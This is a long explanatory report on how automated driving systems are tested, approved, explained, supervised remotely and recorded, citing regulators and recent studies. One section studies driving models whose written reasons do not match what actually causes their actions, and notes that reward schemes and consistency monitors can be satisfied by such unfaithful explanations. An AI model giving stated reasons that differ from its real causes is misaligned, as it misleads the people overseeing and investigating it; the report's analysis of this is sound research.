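The amount of retesting depends on what changed. After retraining a perception network, engineers should run it on all stored sensor recordings and repeat the full set of closed-loop simulations and a selection of the track tests. Measurements of the tyres and brakes remain valid, but engineers need to repeat the comparison between real and simulated images, because the new network may rely on details that the old one ignored. An end-to-end system has no boundary between perception and planning, so engineers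 have to repeat the tests of every driving function.

They also need scenarios that are not in the training data, because developers add scenarios the system failed to that data. A pass in a similar but new scenario is better evidence that the fault is gone than a pass in the original one.

Software updates also reduce the value of miles already driven. A fleet that covers 400 million miles a year and receives new software every month drives only 33 million miles on each version. Even if no one dies during those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is about 9 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate in the RAND calculation. A manufacturer that wants to count the earlier miles has to show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

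How much of this an authority should check is still open. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would avoid a new approval for each model update. The manufacturers' alliance wants to allow small changes to the ODD without full recertification, and warns that heavy documentation slows improvements. Both concerns are reasonable, since slow approval can leave vehicles with a known fault on the road. But lighter approval depends on the manufacturer catching its own regressions, so the authority should at least see the scenario-by-scenario comparison.

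### Safety cases against fixed tests

NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft GTR in January 2026. In their replies, consumer advocates and manufacturers both support safety cases and say that the "competent and careful human driver" standard needs measurable criteria. They disagree mainly about who should check the manufacturer's safety case, and when.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA or outside experts to assess each safety case independently, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also wants manufacturers to keep meeting existing federal vehicle standards, with only limited exemptions. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported it.

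The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the GTR but opposes a review before deployment in the United States. It argues that such a review amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to carry out. It adds that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft. It would prefer document audits and a focus on monitoring after release. It also objects to the statement that an ADS "shall not cause" a collision, because sensors can be obscured and no car can stop instantly. It suggests the absence of unreasonable risk as the standard instead.

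Fixed tests have a public pass mark that courts can enforce, and a manufacturer cannot argue away a collision with the test dummy. But a few runs cannot establish that a system's failure rate is low, and manufacturers can practise for the tests. A safety case can cover rare events and conditions that no track can reproduce, but a skilled writer can make a weak one look convincing. Fixed tests therefore work best as a minimum that excludes plainly incompetent systems, with a safety case for the risks they cannot measure.

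The alliance is right that few authorities have the expertise to review these cases well. But if they rely on monitoring instead, a system twice as deadly as the average driver would kill six or seven people over 300 million miles before the death count alone could show, with 95% confidence, that it was worse. Investigators can act sooner if a single crash reveals an obvious fault, but an independent reviewer could find the fault before anyone dies.

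## How a driving system's decisions can be explained

An automated car is travelling at 10 m/s along a street. A pedestrian 25 metres ahead, half hidden by a van at the kerb, steps towards the road. Further on, another car's brake lights are on. The automated car brakes at 3 m/s².

The car may have reacted to the brake lights, or to the van because it blocks the view, even though the pedestrian is the more obvious reason. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a person, but it is faithful only if it names what actually caused the decision. The methods below each give a different kind of explanation for this scene.

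### Reading the system's intermediate results

In a modular system, engineers can log what each module passes to the next. The perception module might detect, with 64% confidence, a pedestrian 3.5 metres to the right of the car's centreline, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. The prediction module then calculates that they will be in the path of the 1.8-metre-wide car between 1.9 and 3.1 seconds from now. The car would reach the pedestrian in 2.5 seconds at its present speed, so the planner brakes.

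The system already computes everything in the log, so logging requires only storage. The log explains the planner's choice well if the planner has no other input. However, it does not explain why the perception module detected a pedestrian, and the module may have mistaken a life-size photograph on the side of a van for one. If the module discards objects detected with less than 50% certainty, the log will also omit a real pedestrian detected with 45% certainty.

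An end-to-end system produces no such list. Engineers can train a small extra network, called a decoder, to turn the system's internal numbers into a map of the lanes and occupied spaces around the car. A map of 100 by 100 metres in half-metre squares has 40,000 values. In this scene, the pedestrian's square might show an 80% chance of being occupied. A small decoder can run in every cycle, or later on stored data. The map shows that the system holds information about the pedestrian, but the part that generates the path may not use it.

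A concept layer makes the system readable by design. The designers make the network score the scene on named concepts and calculate its braking from those scores alone. For example, deceleration might be 2.4 × "pedestrian near the road" + 1.0 × "view blocked" + 2.0 × "car ahead braking". With scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 3.0 m/s², of which the pedestrian contributes 1.9.

This takes almost no extra computing time, but people have to label the concepts in a large number of training images. A cause that is not among the labeled concepts, such as a ball rolling into the road, cannot appear in the explanation. The scores can also reflect things other than the concepts they are named after. For example, if the score for "view blocked" rises whenever a large white vehicle is nearby, the car may be braking for white vehicles.

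### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

A saliency map marks the parts of the camera image that affected the decision most. One common method calculates how much the braking would change if each pixel changed slightly:

s_ij = |∂a/∂x_ij|

Here a is the deceleration and x_ij is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. The calculation takes roughly two to three times as much computing as the decision itself. Another method covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the system again for each patch. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 1920 × 1080 pixels needs 8,160 runs, far too many for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

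In the example, the map might show a bright patch where the pedestrian overlaps the van, but it would not show whether the network responded to her arm or to the edge of the van. The first method can also miss the cause. If the network is already almost certain that she is there, making her coat slightly darker barely changes its output, and the map stays dark where she stands.

Some saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's decision, mainly trace outlines. Engineers can test for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, which should greatly change any map that depends on what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some widely used methods produce much the same map afterwards.

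A counterfactual explanation has the form "without the pedestrian, the car would not have braked". Engineers obtain it by removing the pedestrian from the scene and running the system again. This is easy in a simulator, but in a recorded image an editing program has to fill in the background, and the network may still detect the pedestrian from a leftover shadow. Each counterfactual also needs at least one extra run, so most have to be produced after the drive.

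Counterfactual tests, which remove an object from a scene to see whether the car's decision changes, can mislead when either of two objects would have been enough to cause the decision. If a car would brake for either a pedestrian or the brake lights of the car ahead, removing only the pedestrian changes nothing, so she wrongly appears irrelevant. Testers then have to remove objects in combination, and ten objects give 1,024 versions of the scene.

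### Reasoning in words

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and outputs a written reason and a driving path. For example, it might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and then output a path in which the car brakes.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one such model. It receives images and the car's recent motion, and writes its reasoning word by word. A separate component, the action expert, then starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into the car's acceleration and the curve of its path over the next six seconds.

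NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with written explanations of the driver's decisions. Human labellers or an AI model wrote each explanation, using the two seconds before a decision to identify possible causes and the next six seconds to determine what the driver did. Each explanation had to name a decision and its causes, because free-form explanations often contained vague advice to be cautious or superficial causes such as sunny weather.

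To measure the effect on driving, NVIDIA trained versions of a small model on the same data. It compared the best of six proposed paths with the path the human driver took.

| Output of the model | Average error over six seconds, ordinary scenes | Average error over six seconds, difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Short action labels, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
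| Written reasons, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

In difficult scenes, about half of the improvement came from labels such as "gentle decelerate", which give no reason. The rest came with the written reasons, but this does not show that the model bases its path on them. Learning to write reasons may instead have improved the model's internal representation of the scene.

The paper also reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation, where the other road users followed recorded paths. NVIDIA's web page *LLM Info* (2026) instead gives 35% as the figure for close encounters. The simulation used only 75 scenarios, so these percentages may rest on few events.

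Writing out its reasoning also takes a driving system time. NVIDIA reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car at 30 m/s travels about 3 metres. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) treats the reasoning stage as the main source of delay, followed by path generation.

By August 2026, NVIDIA described the open Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres rather than in cars. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and needs more than 70 gigabytes of graphics memory. Developers use such a model to train a smaller one for the car. The teacher's written reasons do not explain the smaller model's decisions, because that model may have learned to produce the same path from different features of the scene.

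### True of the scene, false of the cause

Suppose two cars encounter a pedestrian behind a van, and both output the sentence "Braking for the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van." The sentence describes the scene correctly in both cases, but car A is reacting to the pedestrian, while car B is reacting to brake lights further ahead.

| Scene | Car A brakes at | Car B brakes at |
|---|---|---|
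| Original | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Pedestrian removed | 0 | 3 m/s² |
| Brake lights switched off | 3 m/s² | 0 |

The next time a pedestrian steps out and no other car is braking, car B will not slow down, even though anyone who relied on its explanation would expect it to.

Training can produce a car like B because the labels describe why a human driver probably braked. The model learns to write what a labeller would have written and to drive as the driver did. If pedestrians and brake lights often appear together in the training data, the model's explanation can come to depend on the pedestrians and its path on the brake lights. NVIDIA tells labellers to prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, over a red light further on. This makes the labels more accurate, but they still describe the human driver's reasons.

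*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish objects that influence the car's motion from other visible objects. It classifies an object as active if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A dormant object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. A distractor is visible but irrelevant, such as a car parked well out of the way.

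The best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the 7,285 questions correctly, while random guessing would score 45.8%. NVIDIA built Alpamayo-1.5 on this general model, but Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%. Some of that loss may be due to format, because answers that the scoring program could not read counted as wrong. On average, though, the models trained for driving were worse at rejecting distractors than at recognising active objects, and the general models showed the opposite pattern. Driving models may therefore be especially prone to naming a conspicuous object that had no effect.

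### Testing whether the action depends on the explanation

Engineers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the factor it cites, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the car's action changes. They can change the factor in the image or inside the network. For example, if a decoder can detect a pedestrian from certain activations, engineers can replace those activations with ones from a run without the pedestrian. If the car still brakes just as hard, its braking did not depend on those activations. Engineers should also replace unrelated activations as a control, because any disturbance may alter the car's path.

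Researchers can also edit a written explanation. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. In one type of edit, a language model rewrote the decision, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". The driving model then generated a new path from the edited text and the original images.

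Even a harmless paraphrase can shift the path a little, so the researchers subtracted that shift. They also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras, to get a scale for each model. The last column of the table comes from a separate check on unedited outputs and shows how often the path ended on the side, left or right, that the model's text had named.

| Model and dataset | Shift after deleting the text | Shift after rewriting the decision | Shift after blanking the cameras | Path ends on the stated side |
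|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's written explanations usually agree with the paths it plans, but the path changes more when the explanation is missing than when it is wrong. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction such as "turn left", so the explanation and the path may both follow that instruction without the explanation influencing the path. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to how the system chose its path.

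Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to the meaning of the text. Rewriting the decision in the text moved the end of the model's path by 2.1 metres on average, a substantial distance on a road. But deleting the text had hardly more effect than rewording it, so the model can apparently find much the same path without any written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that this is possible because the action expert also has access to the processed images and the car's motion history.

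The Alpamayo models' paths ended on the stated side no more often than chance would predict. Bends may partly explain this, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was heading. Even so, a passenger who read "nudge left" would have learned almost nothing about where the path ended.

Manalu and colleagues also removed the object that the model had named from the images, along with its shadow and reflections, and had the model write new reasoning. Encouragingly, the new text no longer treated the object as present, but the new path did not always match the new text. The researchers give examples of these mismatches but do not report how often they occurred.

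A text effect of 19%, measured against the effect of blanking the cameras, does not mean that the text contributes a fifth of the decision, because blanking the cameras is an extreme change. If the cameras show a clear road and the text falsely mentions a pedestrian, the model should arguably rely on the cameras. But if changing the text barely changes the model's path, the text is poor evidence of why the car acted, even if the path is safe.

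Other studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory reasoning did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path, but they tested this in only one scene. Song and colleagues, as summarised by Manalu and colleagues, trained models with and without written reasoning. Planning stayed strong without it, and they suggested that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that prompting models to reason about alternative situations made their decisions more cautious and their explanations more varied. Written reasoning can thus change a model's general behaviour even when the specific reason it gives has little influence.

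### Making words and action agree

NVIDIA tried to align a driving model's reasoning with its actions through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. A program extracts the intended behaviour from the written reasoning and compares it with the model's path. The model receives 1 point if both steering and speed match and 0 otherwise. Another AI model grades the reasoning against the labelled reason. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%.

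Car B could receive the maximum reward under this scheme. It states that it will brake for the pedestrian, which is the reason a labeller would also have given, and its path includes braking. The rewards penalise contradictions, but neither depends on what caused the braking.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses a trained critic called Pinocchio to check for inconsistencies between the scene, the reasoning steps and the action. The paper reports more consistent reasoning and better performance in unfamiliar scenes. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes earlier work on monitors that flag or reject mismatches while the car is driving. Such a monitor could stop a car that announces a move to the left but plans one to the right, but it would not detect anything wrong with car B.

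*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes the reasoning directly from the state of the planner that produced the path. Like the log of a modular system, the resulting text reflects what the planner used, but it cannot explain why the planner received information about a pedestrian.

### Japan's questions about end-to-end systems

The methods above help to different degrees with the three concerns Japan raised about end-to-end systems in October 2026: limited visibility, poor reproducibility and difficult crash analysis.

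Decoded maps and written reasons make more of the system visible, but the experiments above suggest that an authority should not accept them as explanations until the manufacturer has tested whether the system's actions depend on them.

Alpamayo's action expert starts from random numbers, so identical images can lead to different paths. This part of the reproducibility problem is easy to solve. If the manufacturer records those numbers along with the images and the exact software version, engineers can repeat a decision almost exactly on the same type of computer. They cannot repeat it as precisely on the road, because the light and the pedestrian's movements will differ slightly.

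Counterfactual explanations, which show how the system would have acted if the scene had been different, are the most useful kind for crash analysis. If a car hits a pedestrian who was partly hidden by a van, investigators can rerun the recorded scene with more light, without the van or with the pedestrian fully visible, and see under which conditions the car would have braked. They may learn that it fails to detect people who are more than half hidden. This would help an authority decide whether to restrict the system, but it would not identify a faulty line of code for engineers to correct.

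According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wants to discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems before considering any amendments. Japan has not proposed requiring these systems to be readable. In the EU, the AI Act sets transparency and record-keeping duties for high-risk AI. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, explain that these duties apply to vehicles through sector-specific acts, and that it is not yet settled which of a car's AI systems count as safety components.

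### Whether behaviour tests are enough

There is a good case for judging a driving system by its behaviour alone. A pedestrian is safe if the car stops, whatever made it stop, and a system whose inner workings are fully understandable can still drive badly. Driving tests for humans also assess behaviour. Requiring understandable inner workings might also exclude the system that would injure the fewest people.

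Current approaches to approval largely fit this view. The tests, audits and monitoring in the new UN rules do not require anyone to be able to interpret the network, and the Dutch proposal for an AI management system would not change that.

Research on explanations gives this view some support. Across the 13 models that Chembu and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy on causal questions and error in the predicted path was only −0.1. A model that explains traffic well therefore does not necessarily drive well. But the path error measured distance from a human driver's path in recorded scenes, so it is weak evidence of safety in unfamiliar ones.

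Behaviour tests can miss the cause of a decision, which determines how far a result applies to other situations. Suppose one car brakes for pedestrians and another brakes only when the car ahead does. Both would pass 60 track runs if a car ahead always braked before the pedestrian, but one run without that car would tell them apart. That run would also be a behaviour test, so testing behaviour and explaining decisions are less opposed than they seem.

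Explanations can help testers choose which run to do on a track. If a scene has ten objects that can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, too many to try them all. A saliency map that highlights the brake lights would suggest which one to try. If the map is wrong, the testers lose ten minutes.

Requiring manufacturers to replay recorded decisions with changes that the authority chooses would be more useful than requiring only a written reason for every decision. Car B already provides written reasons, so a rule that required nothing more would be easy to satisfy. Replays would work for both modular and end-to-end systems. The authority would need access to the sensor data and the exact software, or would have to trust the manufacturer to run the replays honestly.

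## What drivers, remote operators and investigators are shown

Drivers, remote operators and crash investigators need different information about an automated car, and they have different amounts of time to take it in. The driver needs to know who is driving and whether she will be needed, and she may have only seconds to find out. A remote operator, who supports the car from a control room, has between a few seconds and a few minutes to work out what it is stuck on. A crash investigator needs to know why the car acted as it did, and can spend weeks finding out. A list of 40 detected objects is useful to the investigator, but a driver looking up from her phone has no time to read it.

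### Who is driving now

Mode confusion is a false belief about whether the driver or the ADS is driving. In its most dangerous form, the driver thinks the ADS is active when it is not. Suppose a driver presses the button to activate the ADS on a wet motorway, but it does not switch on because rain is outside its ODD, and she picks up her phone without checking. If she looks up five seconds later, a car moving at 30 m/s will have travelled 150 metres.

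The mistake is easier to make if the car also has a driver-assistance mode. The car may then keep steering and holding its distance much as the ADS would, so the driver cannot tell from the car's movement that she has to watch the road. In May 2026 the UN working group put transitions from automated driving to driver assistance on a list of future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The draft of GTR No. 26, as quoted by Sidley, requires the automated driving system to give "immediate feedback to indicate success or failure" when someone tries to activate it. China's GB 44721-2026 regulates how the car signals that the system is ready, active or switched off, 蔺 reports. The difference between "ready" and "active" matters most, because a driver can easily mistake a light that means the system can be switched on for one that means it is already on.

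Drivers can also be confused during a handover. If a driver asks for control but isn't paying enough attention, the ADS might cancel the handover and carry on driving. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed requiring the car to tell the driver promptly that it has cancelled the handover and why, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Without that message, the driver might think she is steering when the car is still largely steering itself.

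Testers can evaluate these displays with the Clear and Unambiguous Questionnaire, a nine-item scale for Level 2 and Level 3 cars that GlobalAutoRegs lists among the UN group's papers. A driver who has misunderstood a display may still rate it as clear, so testers should also stop the simulator at random moments and ask who is driving.

Other road users cannot see the dashboard. In October 2026 Japan proposed technical requirements for marker lamps that shine steadily on the front and rear of the car while the ADS drives. About 70% of respondents in Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany supported making automated driving visible from outside. The lamps would help police tell whether a driver holding a phone is breaking the law.

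### Displays of the system's confidence

A confidence display uses a bar, colour or number to show how reliably the ADS can drive in the current conditions. Its purpose is trust calibration, meaning that people rely on the system when it is reliable and get ready to act when it is not.

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Tove Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope, and the other did not. On average, the drivers with the display took control faster when necessary, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the system less. The researchers interpreted this as better-calibrated trust, but lower trust is an improvement only if drivers would otherwise trust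 the system too much.

In *Automation transparency* (2019), Alexander Kunze and colleagues tested such a display in a simulator. It showed the system's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while participants worked on a visual search task. The display led to safer takeovers, and people looked at the road more when uncertainty was high. But it also increased their workload and interfered with the search task. This is a serious drawback at Level 3, where the fallback user is supposed to be free to do something else, because she is supervising the car again if she has to keep checking a number.

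Both experiments used a simulator, where researchers can make the displayed uncertainty match the actual difficulty. A real system has to estimate the difficulty. If a car shows 90% confidence on 1,000 stretches of road, it should handle about 900 of them. Neural networks often give high confidence scores to images unlike any in their training data, so the bar could stay green in unfamiliar conditions, when the driver needs a warning.

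False alarms are another problem. Suppose the car needs the driver once every ten hours, and the display turns amber once an hour on average, including before 90% of the times the driver is needed. Then only about one amber signal in 11 precedes a real need, and after a few weeks many drivers would probably stop looking up when they appear.

Specific advance information, such as "Motorway ends in 12 minutes", avoids much of this because the driver does not have to estimate the network's reliability and can check the message against what happens.

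### What explanations do to trust and driving

Spoken explanations leave the driver's eyes free, but their wording matters. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues had 64 people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Before it braked, some drivers heard what the car was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard nothing.

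Drivers who heard only what the car would do drove poorly. Those who heard only why it would act drove better, and people preferred these messages. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, so a manufacturer that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would have rejected the safest version. The participants were still driving, though, so the results may not apply to someone who has been watching a film for half an hour.

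Explanations can raise people's trust in a self-driving car without making it drive any better. In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Na Du and colleagues tested four kinds of simulated ride on 32 participants. People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it did so afterwards or not at all.

More recent work suggests that people judge the driving partly by the explanation. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), Robert Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 participants simulated drives with correct or faulty explanations. Participants rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. A fluent explanation can probably also make bad driving look good, which is worrying because, as the previous section showed, a driving model's written reasons may have little to do with its actions.

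Detailed explanations can have a similar effect. In *A transparency paradox?*, Daniel Omeiza and colleagues (2025) tested 39 people in simulated automated drives with either specific or vague explanations. Specific explanations made passengers feel safer when the car's perception system made few errors. When it made more errors, specific explanations revealed them and passengers became more anxious. That anxiety was arguably justified, so a company that tried to minimise it would end up hiding faults.

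Neither of the 2025 experiments measured takeovers. The evidence that displays improve how drivers act, rather than how they feel, comes from the older simulator studies, which offer much stronger evidence for short messages about the cause than for continuous commentary.

### What buyers have to be told

Drivers interpret every display based on what they already believe about the car. If a driver thinks the car can handle roadworks, a status light that stays on as she approaches traffic cones will reassure her, whether or not she is right.

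Under China's new standard, manufacturers must tell users the car's automation level, what it can do, its limits, its control strategy and how the user's role changes. 蔺 reports that they can do this through the manual, their websites and the car's screen. The screen is the most useful because it reaches people who borrow, rent or buy the car second-hand and never see the sales material. It can also show what has changed after a software update.

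Good disclosure explains what the ODD means for the decisions a driver has to make. A manufacturer may describe its limit to an authority as a minimum visibility in metres, but the buyer needs to know whether the car will hand back control in fog and how much warning she will get. She also needs to know whether she may sleep, which "Driver must remain available" does not make clear.

A driver-assistance system's name can mislead drivers even when its instructions are careful. In a study published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems, giving them only the names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding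 that Tesla's use of the name in its marketing was misleading.

Industry observers cited by 蔺 expect the Chinese standard to end exaggerated advertising. That seems optimistic, because although a duty to state the limits adds accurate information, the buyer may have seen the advertisement months before she reads about the limits.

### Four kinds of remote support

Companies use "remote operator" for jobs with very different responsibilities. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed four categories to the UN working group, which has not yet agreed on them. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposal. The last two columns of the table follow from what each job involves.

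| Kind of support | What the remote person does | Who drives | What the person has to see | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables an ADS feature until someone lifts the order | The ADS, until the car has stopped or a driver has taken over | Where each car is, and whether it has stopped safely | A whole fleet |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The ADS | A map with positions, faults and battery levels | Many |
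| Remote assistance | Gives the ADS information | The ADS | Views around the car, its planned path and the question it needs answered | Several, one request at a time |
| Remote driving | Performs the dynamic driving task | The remote person | Live video with little delay, speed and the state of the connection | One |

Remote assistance, unlike remote driving, leaves the ADS in control of the car. If a robotaxi stops behind a parked van, a remote assistant can confirm that the car may cross the centre line, but the ADS decides when to cross and still has to brake for an oncoming cyclist. A remote driver would steer the car around the van and be solely responsible for noticing the cyclist.

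A remote assistant who receives a request from a car has usually not been watching that car. A live picture of a stationary van doesn't show whether it has just stopped for a delivery or has been there since morning. A recording of the last 20 seconds and the system's description of the problem would help. If the software has classified the van as waiting in traffic, the assistant can correct that directly.

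The British paper also suggests possible requirements for how an ADS should behave when the remote support it expects does not arrive. The connection is most likely to fail in tunnels, in crowds and after disasters, situations where cars may also need help most. NHTSA has listed remote assistance as a possible chapter of its voluntary guidance.

### How far a car travels during the delay

Remote operators always see video that is slightly out of date, because capturing, compressing, sending and displaying each image takes time. Their commands also take time to reach the car. The table shows how far the car moves during these delays.

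| Total delay | At 10 km/h | At 50 km/h | At 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.3 m | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.8 m | 4.2 m | 10.0 m |
| 1 s | 2.8 m | 13.9 m | 33.3 m |

Suppose a child steps into the road 32 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver in the car who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops after 30 metres. A remote driver with the same reaction time, plus a total delay of 0.3 seconds, would need about 34 metres and would hit the child at roughly 18 km/h.

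Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who corrects a drift does not see the result at once, so she may turn the wheel further and then have to correct in the other direction. Lower speeds reduce both problems. A changing delay is worse than a steady one because she can't get used to it, and if the picture freezes on an empty road, she may not notice at once. The display should therefore show the age of the image, and the car should slow down by itself when the image gets too old.

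Delay does less harm in remote assistance because the ADS continues to perform the driving task. The remote assistant's answer can still be out of date. If she confirms that a lane is clear and a motorcycle enters it half a second later, the car must rely on its own sensors.

### How many cars one person can support

A remote driver can control only one car at a time. The number of cars a remote assistant can support depends on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes.

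Suppose each car sends an average of one request an hour, at random times, and each request takes an average of one minute to handle. One assistant with 20 cars is then busy a third of the time. By the standard formula for queues, one request in three has to wait, and the average wait over all requests is 30 seconds. If five assistants share 200 cars, there are twice as many cars per assistant, but the average wait falls to 12 seconds because a request waits only when all five are busy.

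Robotaxi fleets have operated with far fewer remote assistants than cars. In 2023 Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received assistance 2 to 4% of the time. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

These averages assume that the requests are independent. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent many requests for confirmation at the affected junctions. The company later wrote that the spike caused a backlog and that the delays contributed to congestion. In the example above, if all 200 cars sent a request at once, the five assistants would need 40 minutes to answer them. An authority assessing a service should therefore ask about the worst hour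 as well as the average ratio, and about what the cars do while they wait.

### What the recorder stores

Investigators' main source of data on board the vehicle is the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to Doherty (2021), the UN group that developed it wanted data that could be used to establish the cause of a crash and the status of the driving system and the driver.

Most new cars already have an event data recorder, but Chen and Hynd (2025) explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that these recorders typically store data only if a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. The UN rules for event data recorders on EUR-Lex also exclude the date, time, location and information about the driver from the recorded data.

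A DSSAD logs time-stamped events, such as the ADS switching on or off, a takeover request, the car leaving its ODD, a severe fault or the start of a fallback to a mitigated risk condition. It also keeps a detailed record around a triggering event such as a collision. This record includes the car's movements and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*.

The detailed record also includes images. A UNECE paper shows that the UN group corrected the draft of Regulation No. 185 in April 2026 to require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. A UNECE paper from May makes the same change to the GTR, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working party adopted the amendments before the June vote.

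For example, suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s hits a stationary lorry shortly after a handover.

| Time before impact | What happens | In the event log | In the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 minutes | The driver switches the ADS on | Yes | No |
| 14 s | The ADS issues a takeover request | Yes | No |
| 5 s | The driver steers and the ADS switches off | Yes | Yes |
| 0 s | The car hits the lorry | Yes | Yes |

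The log shows that the driver took nine seconds to respond and had control for the last five. In Great Britain, these details could determine who is liable. Chen and Hynd write that if the log confirms that the ADS was driving, the manufacturer or the company authorised to answer for the system is liable instead of the person on board.

The images cover the last 210 metres, but not the road at the moment of the takeover request. A collision that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated suggests that this gap matters. According to a British paper to the UN group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the car gave a first alert lasting 5 seconds and a second lasting 8 seconds, then a third alert to put hands on the wheel. The alerts therefore began at least 13 seconds before the crash, and images from the last 7 seconds would have missed their start.

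How often the recorder takes measurements also matters, because a brief press of the brakes can fall between two samples half a second apart. For a revision of the rules on event data recorders, regulators chose ten samples a second over two, despite objections from industry. At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels 3 metres between samples at the higher rate and 15 at the lower.

Near misses do not yet trigger a detailed record, but in March 2026 the UN group was discussing whether they should. Without one, a car that misses a child by 20 centimetres may leave only a few entries in the log, although the same fault could kill somebody next time. In February the group had also left open whether the storage must withstand fire.

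Investigators also need access to the data. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for an interface that follows a public standard, so police would not depend on a manufacturer's private tools to retrieve the data. The car's display must also show when the driver switched the system on and off. A driver would need the exact times to prove that the ADS was active when a speed camera flashed, but data-protection rules may restrict access to them.

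### What the recorder cannot reveal

An older industry guide, SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)*, recommends recording 39 data elements to establish what the system "saw" and "did". Even a complete record of both may not show why the system acted as it did.

Suppose the images of another crash show a lorry for the full seven seconds, but the stored list of detected objects includes it only for the last two. Investigators know that perception failed for five seconds, but they cannot tell from the record whether low sun, the lorry's colour or its unusual angle caused the failure. With an end-to-end system, they might see only that a lorry was in view and the car did not brake.

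Replays like those described in the previous section could reveal the cause, but the recorder's images may not be good enough for them. A person can see from the images what was on the road, but compression can remove fine detail that affects a network's output, and replaying a network that combines six cameras with radar requires all of those inputs. Six cameras, each producing 30 uncompressed full-HD images a second, generate about 16 gigabytes in 14 seconds. A car could store that much after a crash, but it would have to keep the most recent seven seconds in memory throughout every trip.

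The manufacturer also has to keep every software version that is still on the road or under investigation. If the car received an update between the crash and the inspection and nobody archived the old version, investigators cannot test the network that was controlling the car when it crashed.

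## How people take back control

After a takeover request, a driver has to notice the signal, put down whatever she is holding, look at the road, work out what the traffic is doing, decide how to respond, and then steer or brake. For the driver on the motorway, who had ten seconds and began to steer after six, the steps might go like this:

| Time after the request | Distance covered at 30 m/s | What she does | What she knows |
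|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15 m | Hears the tone | Something needs her attention |
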